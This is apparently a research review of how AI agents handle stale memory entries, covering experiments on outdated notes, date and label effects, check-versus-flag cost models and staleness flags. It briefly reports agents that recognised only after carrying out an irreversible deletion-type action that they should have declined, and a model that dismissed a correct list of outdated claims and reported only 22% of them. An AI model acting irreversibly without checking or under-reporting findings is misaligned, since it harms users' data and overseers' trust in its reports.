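Hu and Ramachandran studied what happens when these marks are missing or misleading. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 300 short scenarios. In each scenario, the model chose one of three actions.

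In half of the scenarios, the Benefit suite, the model needs its memory. A user might ask it to book their usual airline, which is named only in a stored note. In the other half, the Safety suite, the prompt also contains the current value from an authoritative tool. For example, the calendar lists a meeting in Room B, but a stale note lists it in Room A.

Hu and Ramachandran used two measures. Stale-value reliance is the share of cases in which the model's action $\hat{a}$ matches the outdated value:

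$$\text{reliance} = \Pr(\hat{a} = a_{\text{stale}})$$

The other measure compares accuracy with a memory to the same model's accuracy without one:

$$\Delta_{\text{mem}} = \text{accuracy with memory} - \text{accuracy without memory}$$

The same behaviour can produce very different values of $\Delta_{\text{mem}}$. In the Benefit suite, the models could only guess without memory and were right about a third of the time, so always following a stale note lowered their accuracy by about 35 points. In the Safety suite, they were right at least 98% of the time without memory, so always following the note would lower their accuracy by nearly 100 points.

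In the Benefit suite, the models acted on the stale value in 92%, 99%, 100% and 100% of cases, from the smallest model to the largest. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, which seems harsh for this suite because the prompt contained no current value to contradict the note, and when the note was correct, following it made the models right 94% to 100% of the time. Letting the models reason before answering didn't help, since reasoning can't reveal a change that the prompt doesn't mention. The rate stayed at 100% for the largest model and rose from 92% to 99% for the smallest.

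The Safety suite is more informative because the models could have avoided the error. When a plain stale note appeared beside the current value, the smallest model followed the note in 19% of cases and the other three almost never did. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note more convincing in three steps, for instance by giving it a later date. At the last step, the smallest model followed it 63% of the time and the largest, with 8 billion parameters, followed it every time.

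### Which marks matter most

To find out which features of a note caused this, Hu and Ramachandran made 16 versions of each Safety scenario, covering every combination of four changes to the stale note. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to stale-value reliance, averaged over the other three:

| Change to the stale note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the heading that marks it as a note | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
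| Date it after the current value, not before | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Give it an official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Place it first, not last | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

The heading helped models of every size, and its wording mattered at least for the smallest model. The 0.6B model followed a wrong item 31% of the time when Hu and Ramachandran presented it as a memory, and 62% of the time when they presented the same item as a document. For the 8B model, both figures were about 3% or lower. Software that inserts memory entries under a heading such as "Documents" may therefore make small models more likely to follow wrong entries.

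The source had a weaker effect. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) similarly found that the models it tested followed recency more consistently than explicit information about reliability. In *Concept-Grounded Attention*, three large models used a rule in the prompt to decide whether independent sources confirmed a claim. They presented unconfirmed claims as established in 19% to 54% of cases when given the raw reports, and in 66% to 68% when given the claims with their sources. When the claims carried an explicit status instead, gpt-oss-120b, one of the three, made no unsupported assertions, though it often answered "unknown" when it should have called the claim unconfirmed.

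Similarly, Zhan and colleagues found that naming a source in an entry's wording did little to stop forbidden actions, while a separate label stopped nearly all of them. Models seem to do better when someone has already worked out what the source implies.

Hu and Ramachandran also tried three ways of presenting a conflict between a stale and a current item:

| What the model received | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
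|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both items, unmarked | 49% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| Both items, each with its date and source | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| Only the current item | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding dates and sources raised accuracy at every model size, but removing the stale item raised it more, especially for the two smaller models. The estimates of these gains are imprecise. For the 8B model, dates and sources raised accuracy by 54 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 38 to 70.

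### Wrong timestamps

The two larger models gained the most from correct dates, and false dates misled them the most. The same ability probably explains both results, since a model that compares dates well will use a false date as readily as a true one. Hu and Ramachandran found that reliance on the stale note jumped as soon as it was dated one day after the current item, and that dating it even later added little. The larger models read the dates correctly when asked, so they weren't confused about which item was later.

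This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the four models differ in training as well as size. The later date also increased reliance by 53 points in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and by 41 points in one with 8 billion, but by only 6 points in one with 1 billion.

The models' choice is also easier to defend than a reliance of 100% suggests. If the calendar entry dates from 1 May and the note from 2 May, a careful person might well conclude that the meeting had moved and nobody had updated the calendar. The model is wrong only because the test always treats the calendar as correct. The jump disappeared when Hu and Ramachandran restored the heading that marked the stale item as a note, perhaps because the model could again distinguish the record from somebody's note about it.

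In a different task, larger models were less sensitive to false dates. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to rank 100 passages by relevance to a query. They then added invented publication dates, one year apart, with the newest dates on the lowest-ranked passages, and had the models rank the passages again. The dates affected every model's ranking, but the top ten passages became 3.9 to 4.8 years newer on average with Llama-3-8B and only 1.3 to 1.4 years newer with GPT-4o.

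A better model should use dates only when they matter to the task. A passage's age usually has little to do with its relevance, but a record's date is good evidence of whether the meeting location it gives is still current. Moving to a stronger model may therefore make an agent depend more on its memory software to record dates correctly.

Software can easily get dates wrong. If it processes a March message about port 5433 late, on 21 April, it may give the new entry that day's date. The old port then looks one day newer than port 5440, which was recorded on 20 April. A one-day difference was enough to cause the jump in Hu and Ramachandran's test. Claude Code's file-based ages can also mislead a model, as can Mem0's invented date for the rumour about Alice.

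*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) distinguishes the date someone revised a page from the date someone collected that revision. Collecting an old revision later doesn't update its text. The experiments kept the text fixed and varied the dates for five models, including Qwen2.5-72B. The main result was that the assigned collection date redirected answers. This suggests that a memory entry should record when its source was current as well as when the agent saved it. The message from March would then keep its March date, even if the agent read it in late April.

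### Telling the model to prefer newer entries

Many memory systems rely on an instruction in the prompt to settle conflicts between memories. *Memori* (2026) reprints an answer prompt from the Mem0 paper that includes dated memories and an instruction to "prioritize the most recent memory" when they contradict each other.

The evidence that dates and labels make models more careful is weak. Hu and Ramachandran told their models to prefer the newest authoritative source, but the instruction had little effect and in some settings increased reliance on the stale note. The instruction is also ambiguous when the note has the later date, because the calendar is then the authoritative source but the note is the newest. Marking the correct item as authoritative worked better for the 4B and 8B models, cutting reliance on the note by 42 and 33 points when it appeared one day newer, but had almost no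 effect on the two smaller models.

*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), which also used small models, found that telling models to use the most recent dated line raised the share of correct answers from 62.9% to 65.4%. Retrieving only facts that were still active raised it to 84.2%.

More retrieved text can make it harder for a model to choose the right statement. Poikarayil and colleagues numbered their statements, which works like dating them, and gave Qwen2.5-7B between 64 and 512 tokens of retrieved evidence. Accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the evidence grew, even though the newest statement was always included. On questions with an outdated version, it fell from 26% to 12%.

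These results are much worse than Murshed's, where showing the year was almost enough by itself. Model size probably explains some of the difference, since the weak results come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Conflicts with trained knowledge may also have lowered the scores in Poikarayil and colleagues' test. A private project's port number should be closer to Murshed's case, because the model has no trained knowledge of it.

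### Letting ordinary code choose the newest entry

If a model can't reliably pick the newest entry, a program could do it instead. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested this on the same kind of numbered statements. Their method has three steps:

1. The software retrieves ten pieces of text that may bear on the question.
2. A model extracts the statements that answer it and lists them with their numbers. It doesn't choose between them.
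3. Ordinary code selects the statement with the highest number and returns its value.

For the port, the model would list "5433, 3 March" and "5440, 20 April", and the code would return 5440.

Given a history of 262,000 tokens, the method answered 82% of simple questions correctly with GPT-4o-mini and 93% with GPT-4o. The best earlier memory system in the comparison had reached 54%, though it was a general system not built around this rule. Questions that required combining several facts remained hard, with 27% and 41% answered correctly, respectively. Reddy and Challaram also compared their method with having the same model answer directly from the same retrieved text. Their method scored 10.8 points higher on average, and 21 points higher with the longest history.

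Most of this gain came from splitting the work into two steps, rather than from using code for the second. When Reddy and Challaram kept the extraction step but let a model make the final choice instead of code, accuracy fell by only 2.0 points on average, and not at all with the longest history. Even among the 205 questions with at least two candidates, the model was right 89.8% of the time and the code 95.6%. The model could usually pick the newest statement once it had a short, clean list, even though the paper's first version was titled *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*.

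The comparison between the two-step method and the direct answer also doesn't fully isolate the effect of using two steps, because the two-step version had a different prompt and output format and ran with less randomness.

Code still has practical advantages. It always makes the same choice from the same candidates, and a developer can log the candidates and test the rule separately. But it can't correct a list that contains the wrong subject or a wrong date. In a spot check of about 30 wrong answers, roughly a quarter involved the wrong subject, as when an agent lists the live database's port for a question about staging. If the March message is wrongly dated 21 April, the code will return 5433 every time.

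The rule must also suit the question. On 45 questions from LongMemEval about facts that had changed, the two-step method got 26 right and answering directly got 29 right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One question asked for the user's previous status, and the code returned the current one. A system that always picks the newest entry would make the same mistake on "Which port did staging use in March?"

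### Agents with outdated maps

Most of the experiments so far require only a single answer. *When Memory Lies* tests an agent over a series of moves, so an outdated memory can affect the whole route. The agent moves through a grid of 64 squares, some safe and some holes, with one note about each square. In the main version of the test, about 14% of the notes are out of date at the start. The agent sees the complete current grid at every step, so it never needs the notes.

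The notes still did considerable harm. GPT-4o fell into a hole in 28.0% of runs with no memory and in 74.4% with the outdated notes, and it reached the goal in only 14.4% of runs, down from 28.8%. It also fell early, after 8.5 steps on average, while a successful crossing took 14.5, which suggests that it was walking straight into squares its notes listed as safe.

The remedy is to filter the notes before the agent moves. The software gives the model ten notes at a time with the current grid. The model decides whether each note is stale and gives a brief reason, and the software removes the ones it rejects. These are the shares of runs that ended in a hole:

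| Model | No memory | Outdated notes | Outdated notes, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Filtering removed most of the harm for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The way the software asked for the judgement made a large difference to GPT-4o, which still failed in 66.0% of runs when it had to review all 64 notes in a single query. This fits Reddy and Challaram's result, since in both cases the model did better when it handled a narrow question before the main task.

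None of the four models fell less often with filtered notes than with no notes. This is unsurprising because the current grid already contained everything they needed. An agent that can't see the whole grid might benefit from memories that are still correct, but the experiment didn't test that. The GLM-5.1 results also warrant some caution because the model's success rates with no memory and with filtered notes were identical in all three versions of the test.

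Better filtering would probably not have helped much more, because GPT-4o did about equally well when the researchers supplied perfect labels. The model sometimes stepped into a hole even though the software had removed the incorrect note and the grid showed the hole.

Filtering also depends on how well the model can read the current state. When the grid was given as text, the four models in the table were good at finding stale notes, with average F1 scores above 0.88. When the same grid was given as a picture, Qwen3.6-Plus stayed at 0.887 but GLM-5.1 fell to 0.067. GLM-5.1 explained its judgements fluently and without expressing doubt, but often described squares that weren't in the picture. In a small test of navigation from pictures, filtering didn't consistently help.

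### What is missing for stronger models

Hu and Ramachandran tested labels and dates only on small models, with fixed text and three answer options. Their "tool" was a line in the prompt, so the models could not query it again. One of the strongest current models might detect that a note's date looks implausible, or it might rely on a false date even more than the small models did. No published experiment appears to have varied a stale note's label and date in the same way for such models.

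The closest evidence comes from a memory system tested by its own developers. *Cognis* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 answered 92.5% of LongMemEval's questions about time correctly when it used the system's dated memories, while the lowest-scoring model answered 84.2% correctly. Stronger models seem to make better use of dated memories, but these scores measure the whole system and don't isolate the effect of the dates.

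In most of these experiments, a date helps because the prompt contains two values to compare. On 2 May the agent has only one value for the port, so the date can at most give it a reason to open the configuration file. Hu and Ramachandran's models had no file to open, so their results can't show whether an age notice makes an agent check more often. The results also don't show whether "60 days ago" works better than a raw timestamp, as the comment in Claude Code's source suggests.

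## When to check a memory and when to flag it

On 2 May the agent can give the port from its note, give it with a warning, or open the configuration file first. Checking every note would prevent most stale answers, but an agent with hundreds of notes would spend much of its time rereading files. The agent can choose by estimating the average time each option takes and the average harm from its wrong answers.

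### Comparing the costs

The comparison needs five quantities:

- $p$ is the chance that the fact has changed since the agent recorded it.
- $L$ is the cost of an error that the agent states without a flag.
- $m$ is the cost of the same error with a flag. It should be smaller than $L$, because some readers will look the fact up.
- $f$ is the cost of flagging a fact that is still true, for instance when the user looks it up for nothing.
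- $c$ is the cost of a decisive check, meaning one that always reveals the current value.

| Option | Cost if the fact has changed | Cost if it is still true | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert | $L$ | 0 | $pL$ |
| Flag | $m$ | $f$ | $pm + (1-p)f$ |
| Check | $c$ | $c$ | $c$ |

To estimate $p$, suppose that facts of a certain kind have a half-life $h$, the time in which half of them change. For a note of age $t$,

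$$p = 1 - 2^{-t/h}$$

The numbers that follow are invented for illustration, and all times are in minutes of people's time. The note about the port is 60 days old. If port numbers have a half-life of 60 days, then $p = 0.5$. An unflagged error wastes 10 minutes, a flagged error 3, and an unnecessary flag half a minute. Opening the configuration file takes 0.2 minutes. If the agent has no access to the file, a colleague has to look the port up, which takes 4 minutes. The last row is for the project's programming language, which changes far less often and has a half-life of 20 years.

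| Fact | $p$ | Assert | Flag | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port, agent can open the file | 0.5 | 5 | 1.75 | **0.2** |
| Port, colleague must look it up | 0.5 | 5 | **1.75** | 4 |
| Programming language, agent can open the file | 0.006 | **0.06** | 0.51 | 0.2 |

The agent should therefore open the file if it can, flag the port if only a colleague can look it up, and simply state the programming language.

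Flagging is never the best option when a check causes a smaller loss than an unnecessary flag. A flag causes a loss of at least $f$ whether or not the fact has changed, provided that a flagged error is at least as bad as an unnecessary flag. So an agent that can find the current value in a few seconds should either state the fact or check it, and flag only facts that are harder to check.

The note's age matters too. With the same costs and half-life, the cheapest option for the port changes as follows:

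| Cost of a check | Assert | Flag | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 minutes | For just under 2 days | Never | After that |
| 1 minute | For 6 days | From day 6 to day 19 | After that |
| 4 minutes | For 6 days | After that | Never |

### Inputs the agent has to guess

An agent seldom knows any of these five quantities. The half-life is especially hard to guess, and changes don't happen at a steady rate. A company that moves one database may move all of them in the same week. A memory system could estimate $p$ from its own history by counting how often earlier checks found entries of the same kind out of date.

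A model's own confidence is a poor guide to which memories need checking. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, found that the raw confidence attached to memories was off by about 32 percentage points on average. After they fitted a statistical model to features such as the entry's age and source, the gap fell to 8 points. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, similarly warn that an agent may hold a wrong belief with high confidence. They also distinguish facts that the agent's own actions change from facts that other people or events change. An agent can check its record of what it did to track the changes it made, but that record would not include the colleague's edit of 12 April.

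The half-life formula is also accurate only if the entry was right when the agent wrote it. If 5% of entries were wrong from the start, the chance that the note about the programming language is wrong rises from 0.6% to about 5.5%. Asserting it without checking then loses an average of 0.55 minutes, so a 0.2-minute check becomes worthwhile even for a fact this stable. Chen and colleagues found rates of bad entries much higher than 5% in the memory systems they tested.

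The harm from an error, $L$, depends on what someone does with the answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shipping address that a user supplied 60 days ago. An agent can reasonably send routine documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. The entry's age, source and recorded confidence are the same in both cases, so any score based only on the entry would be the same too.

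Wang and colleagues built this idea into AMV-Guard, a program that decides whether an agent should act, check first or decline. In one experiment, they kept the action and the memory evidence fixed and varied only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard checked first in 0% of low-loss cases, 16% of medium-loss cases and 63% of high-loss cases. It allowed no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the size of the loss allowed them 64% of the time. Codex's rule about drift and effort covers $p$ and $c$ but not $L$, the size of the loss.

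An agent deciding whether to check a memory has to consider what else it could do instead. In Song and Cai's simulated environments, each check uses one of a limited number of steps, so an agent can end with very accurate beliefs and an unfinished task. The values of $m$ and $f$ also depend on how people react to flags, which the agent cannot observe when it writes the answer.

### Actions that cannot be undone

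Suppose the user asks the agent to delete the old test data from the staging database, but another team's database now listens on port 5433. If the agent connects there with the necessary permissions, it could destroy data that people need. An error might now waste 1,000 minutes instead of 10, so acting on the note would waste an expected 500 minutes, while opening the file takes 0.2. Even a fact with $p = 0.006$ would then be worth checking, since acting on it unchecked would waste about 6 minutes on average.

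A flag in the agent's final report gives almost no protection here, because the data are gone by the time the user reads it. The loss from a flagged error, $m$, is then nearly as large as $L$. A flag helps only if the agent raises it before acting and waits for a reply, which amounts to checking with the user.

Waiting also has value when a decision is irreversible. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) cites 1974 work by Arrow and Fisher that assigns a value to keeping an option open until more information arrives. An agent that pauses to check can still delete the data later, but it may be unable to recover data it deleted by mistake. Agents do not reliably pause on their own. Wang and colleagues cite observations of agents that recognised they should have declined an irreversible action only after carrying it out.

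For very costly errors, an ordinary check may not be enough. Suppose a check gives the right result with probability $r$, whether or not the fact has changed. If it confirms the remembered value, the chance that the value is nevertheless wrong is

$$p^{+} = \frac{p(1-r)}{(1-p)r + p(1-r)}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $r = 0.9$, this is 0.1. If deleting from the wrong database would lose 1,000 minutes of work, the expected loss from going ahead after a successful check is still 100 minutes. Refusing and asking the user to do it might take 3 minutes. The agent should refuse whatever the check shows, so it gains nothing by running the check. With a much better check, such as connecting to the database and reading its name, $r$ might be 0.999. The expected loss from going ahead after a successful check then falls to 1 minute, and the check is worth running.

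Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the harm from an error increases, the best choice can change from acting to checking, and then to declining without checking. A check is worth doing only if its result could change what the agent does.

AMV-Guard was tested in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use tools such as messaging and phone settings. Some checks gave noisy results, and some facts had no check.

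| Policy | Harmful actions allowed | Average cost of checks | Cases in which an approved action ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

AMV-Guard was safer and used fewer resources than checking everything, but it approved fewer actions. These figures exclude cases where the agent planned the wrong action from the start. When those cases are included, 7.0% of runs still ended in harm.

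The results were more mixed in AppWorld, a different simulated environment, where Wang and colleagues tested only the core of the method. Harmful actions fell from 19.0% with no checks to 7.9% with AMV-Guard, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 35.5% to 28.0%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the prevented errors would have done. The program needs estimates of that harm, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may have to set them by hand.

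### Whether agents choose the right checks

An agent may know how to check a fact and still choose not to. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) gave models a remembered detail and a new situation, and asked them whether to save the detail permanently, use it once, check an outside source or ask the user. The right source depends on the kind of fact. A restaurant's website can show whether the restaurant will be open next month, but only the user can say which earlier document "make it like last time" refers to when several fit.

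In one version, the models named the right action after reading definitions of all four. In the other, they had to select a tool. The table shows how often they chose to check an outside source in the 18 cases that called for it:

| Model | Naming the action | Selecting a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 72% | 6% |

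All four models chose to check less often when they had to select a tool. The two versions also differed in wording, so the tools may not be the whole cause, and there were only 18 cases. Li and colleagues never ran the tools, so the test measures only the choice. The result still gives reason to doubt that a model that can say when a memory needs checking will check it.

Agents that can't check all their memories also have to choose which ones to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied this choice with sixteen models. In the main scenario, an agent inherits six one-line notes about a business whose figures are declining. One note records that a targeted discount had some success but also a bad outcome, and prohibits using it again. Each note links to its source record, but the agent can open only two of these records. It then has to respond to a competitor's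 price cut, which makes the discount tempting.

In half of the episodes, a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. The note had not changed, but an agent that opened the note's source would also see the newer record. Before choosing, the agent could not tell whether the prohibition had been withdrawn.

The first six models opened the source of this note in 20.1% of episodes, and in 23.1% when Nakayashiki repeated the experiment with new wording. When the note kept its positive result but left out the bad outcome and the prohibition, they opened its source in 67% and 73% of episodes, respectively. The models were much less likely to check a note that read as a settled rule. They should have been more likely to check it, because the rule bore directly on the decision they were about to make.

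When the prohibition had been withdrawn, the models still followed the old note about three times in four. They took the newly permitted action in all 69 episodes where they chose to open the note's source, but in only 3 of the other 231. Almost all the failures therefore came from choosing what to check, not from using what they found.

Nakayashiki next replaced one of the two records the agent had chosen to check with the critical record. In the main run, decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. With ten more models, they rose from 92 to 247 out of 250. This shows how much two checks could have achieved, but the experimenter had to know which record was critical.

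The models did better when they could open more records:

| Records the agent could open | Chose the critical record | Expected from choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

So the models did not avoid the record altogether. They ranked it below the others and reached it once they had checks to spare.

### What improved the choice

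A one-sentence rule helped much more than dates did. Nakayashiki told the models to prefer checking memories that state a limit on one of the options they were considering, without saying which memory was out of date. In a new set of six notes, three stated such limits, and one of those three was out of date. With two checks, the models opened the outdated note's source in 99.7% of episodes, and correct decisions rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150.

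When the models could make only one check, the rule raised how often they opened the right source from 0.3% to 43.7%. Choosing at random among the three limits would have given 33%, so the rule mostly helped the models find the right kind of note and helped less with picking out the stale one. The stale limit also happened to concern the most tempting action. If it had concerned something else, models following the rule might have checked limits that were still in force.

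Adding the date of the latest source record to every note did not help measurably. The share of agents that opened the critical source changed by −4 points (95% interval −11 to +3). The dates showed that three of the sources had changed, but not which change mattered for the decision, so they gave information about $p$ but not $L$. A rule to check the oldest notes first also made no difference.

The wording of such instructions mattered a great deal in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026). Nakayashiki placed an instruction among the agent's stored notes. The instruction either named the record to check or described it as one that could invalidate a direction the agent wasn't planning to take. Claude Opus 5 checked the intended record in all 40 runs with the description and in none of the 40 with the name. When the instruction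 gave the description followed by the name, the model almost never checked the record.

The advantage of the description was small and uncertain across a second group of nine other models. In a follow-up that included a decision, the description moved Claude Opus 5 towards the current record and Claude Fable 5.1 away from it. Nakayashiki doesn't claim to know why. A developer who adds a checking rule to an agent's memory should therefore retest it whenever the model changes.

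### Fingerprints of the cited code

Ordinary software can take over part of the choice by detecting which sources have changed. Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026), in *EA-Graph*, describe a memory for coding agents that stores a fingerprint of the code behind each claim. A fingerprint here is a short code computed from a piece of text, which in practice changes whenever the text does. The system works in four steps:

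1. When an agent verifies a claim, the software identifies the particular values and logic that the claim depends on. If the code refers to a value under another name, the software follows that name to the original definition.
2. It stores a fingerprint of each of these items with the claim.
3. Before an agent relies on the claim again, the software computes the fingerprints afresh.
4. If they all match, the claim stands. If one differs, the software refuses to return the claim as current and names the item that changed.

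For the staging port, the fingerprint would cover only the port setting, so it would change with the colleague's edit on 12 April but not with unrelated edits to the configuration file. After that change, the agent would have to read the new value instead of answering "5433". The fingerprint gives the agent direct evidence in place of a guess about $p$, and computing it doesn't require a language model.

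The narrow scope is important because an agent given broader warnings would probably waste most of its checks. In the test projects, an average update affected about 17 of 96 program behaviours, but a warning for everything that used a changed file would have covered about 88.

Hsu and colleagues prefer refusing an answer to flagging it because they expect the agent to use a flagged answer anyway. They add a third outcome, "unprovable", for claims whose source has changed when the source's new content is unavailable. Searching cannot settle such a claim, so the agent has to report that it cannot tell.

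The evaluation consisted of 42 sessions, using seven generated projects, two models and three kinds of memory. In each session, the agent maintained a translation of a program whose original it could read but not run. An update then changed the original and withheld some of its new content. The agent had to repair the translation and report which of its earlier claims the update had undermined. The F1 score measures how well it identified the affected and unprovable claims, and the repair rate is based on how many hidden tests went from failing to passing.

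| Model | Memory | Median F1 | Median repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fingerprints | 1.00 | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Written notes | 0.27 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 0.29 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Fingerprints | 1.00 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Written notes | 0.97 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 1.00 | 80% |

Fingerprints greatly helped the smaller model find outdated claims, and they beat both alternatives in all seven projects. The written notes were complete and correct when the agent received them, but they recorded only that someone had checked each behaviour and where. The notes were no more useful than having no memory.

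Claude Sonnet 5 usually managed without fingerprints by comparing the new version of the original with the old values in its own translation. Its results with and without fingerprints did not differ significantly.

An agent that found an outdated claim could not always fix the work that relied on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 typically identified every affected claim but repaired only a tenth of the failures. In one session it correctly classified all 17 outdated behaviours, but its attempted fix broke the whole translation, and the number of passing tests fell from 520 to 0.

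These projects were unusually tidy, and Hsu and colleagues ran each combination only once. They also didn't measure how much time or computation the fingerprints saved. Still, the results support using fingerprints for facts tied to a particular place in the code. Software can't fingerprint a user's preference or a spoken agreement, because neither has such a place.

### How a check can mislead

The formula for expected cost treats a check as decisive, but a real check can return a wrong or incomplete answer.

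As with Copilot's checks, a fingerprint can still match when a setting elsewhere overrides the cited lines, and the agent would then confirm the old port. Hsu and colleagues point out that when something missing from the list of fingerprints changes, the result looks exactly like a successful check. They suggest building the list in two independent ways and comparing the results. One of their sessions did this unprompted and found a shared piece of code that no earlier session had recorded.

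The source may also be out of date. If the user's copy of the project doesn't yet include the colleague's edit, the agent can open the right file, read the right line and still answer "5433". In the *EA-Graph* experiment, compiled files from an older version of the program were accidentally left in the folder. Two sessions treated them as evidence and wrongly reported many unaffected claims as outdated, which left their F1 scores at 0.69 and 0.72. Two others found the same files, recognised that they came from a different version, and scored 1.00 and 0.97.

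A source can also be genuine but no longer apply. *TRACE* gives the example of a booking confirmation, which an agent can still trace after someone has cancelled the booking. The agent has to look up the booking's current status to learn about the cancellation.

Finally, the fact may change after the check. If a port has a half-life of 60 days, the chance that it changes in the hour after the agent reads it is about 0.05%, which is low enough to ignore for most purposes. For something with a half-life of an hour, such as the last seats on a popular flight, the chance would be 50%. The agent can reduce this risk by checking immediately before it acts. For the deletion, it could write a script that reads the database's name over the same connection and stops unless it is the expected name.

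A correct check helps only if the agent accepts the result. In one *EA-Graph* session, the software listed exactly the claims that were outdated, but Claude Haiku 4.5 dismissed most of the list in its reasoning and reported only 22% of them.

### Correcting the stored entry

An agent that reads 5440 on 2 May should correct both its answer and the stored entry, as Liu's change to the Codex prompt required. Otherwise, the next use of the entry will require another check or risk another error. Song and Cai's system writes each observed value straight back into the agent's stored beliefs.

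Saving the result can also make a slow check worthwhile when a single answer wouldn't justify it. When only a colleague could look up the port, flagging took 1.75 minutes and a check took 4. But if five sessions need the port that day, five flags take 8.75 minutes, while one check still takes 4 and the other four sessions can use the saved result at almost no further risk.

The correction should keep the old value and mark it as superseded, as PACMI does, so that the agent can still answer questions about the past. However, Wang and colleagues found that about a third of the entries PACMI retrieved for questions about the present were outdated or depended on something outdated. PACMI also checked each question for outdated assumptions, so it needed four times as many supporting model calls as the other systems that updated their memories.

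The agent should also be careful about the dates it records. On 2 May it knows that the file contained 5433 on 3 March and contains 5440 now, but not when the port changed. An entry such as "5433 until 2 May" would be false for the last three weeks of that period. It would be more accurate to store both observations:

- "Staging database: port 5440, read from the configuration file on 2 May."
- "Superseded: port 5433, read from the configuration file on 3 March."

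If the project's change history is available, the agent can add that the edit took place on 12 April.

Keeping the earlier observation also protects against a misleading check. Suppose the entry contained 5440 and the agent read 5433 from an outdated copy of the project. If the agent overwrote the entry, the correct value would be lost. With both observations and their sources in memory, a later agent can see the disagreement and look for a more reliable source.

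When a check confirms the old value, the agent should record the new date of observation, much as Copilot does when it validates a memory. The agent should change the date only if it looked at the source, because citing the entry again does not lower $p$.

If an agent can't check an entry, it should keep the entry in memory and note why it couldn't check it. Hsu and colleagues separate whether a claim still has support from whether to keep the work based on it. In two of their sessions, the agent confused these questions and replaced a withheld value with an empty one, which removed the last verified version. If the configuration file is unavailable on 2 May, "port 5433, last read on 3 March, file unavailable on 2 May" is still a useful lead for whoever looks next.

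## What a staleness flag tells the reader

If the agent can't open the configuration file on 2 May, it can still give the port with a warning. A useful warning might be: "Port 5433 for the staging database comes from my note of 3 March, when I read it in the configuration file. I haven't checked it today, so it may be out of date. The port line in that file shows the current value."

| Part of the flag | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
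|---|---|---|
| The claim | Port 5433 for the staging database | In an answer with several facts, the reader can't tell which one to doubt |
| Its origin | A note, based on the configuration file | The reader can't tell a careful reading from a guess |
| The date of recording | 3 March | The reader can't judge how likely a change is |
| The missing check | Not checked today | The reader may assume that the agent has just looked |
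| A way to check | The port line in the configuration file | The reader has to work out where to look |

The last part should point the reader to the configuration file rather than the memory entry, because the entry only repeats 5433.

A flag changes only how strongly the agent asserts a claim, so it can reduce the number of false statements the agent makes without warning, but not the total number in an answer.

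The flag also includes two facts, that the note dates from 3 March and that the agent did not open the file today. Both would be true even if the port were wrong. A program can confirm them using the memory store and the session log, so an agent can write an accurate flag without knowing whether the port has changed.

A general hedge such as "I may be wrong about the port" lacks the information in a staleness flag. The agent could write the same words about a default it half remembers from training, and the reader would not learn why the number is doubtful or what to do about it.

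A stated probability, such as "there is a 50% chance that the port is still 5433", is more precise than a flag. But the agent would need to know how often ports change, and it seldom does. The reader also can't test the figure by checking this one port, because 50% is consistent with either outcome. The reader would have to check many claims given the same probability and see whether about half are still current.

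### Flagging everything or only some facts

Suppose an agent recalls 100 facts, 20 of them stale and 80 still true. The table compares four ways of flagging them. The figures for random flagging are averages.

| Policy | Stale facts flagged | True facts flagged | Confident errors | Stale share of flagged facts | Stale share of unflagged facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | – | 20% |
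| Flag 24 facts at random | 4.8 | 19.2 | 15.2 | 20% | 20% |
| Flag everything | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20% | – |
| Flag selectively | 16 | 8 | 4 | 67% | 5% |

An agent can avoid confident errors by flagging every fact it recalls, even if it can't recognise stale ones. But a reader with time to check only ten facts can't use these flags to choose which ones, because a flagged fact is no more likely to be stale than recalled facts in general.

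The selective agent leaves four confident errors, but two thirds of its flags mark facts that are stale. A reader who relies on the unflagged facts will be wrong roughly one time in twenty.

The general rule is that a flag multiplies the odds that a fact is stale by the ratio of two rates:

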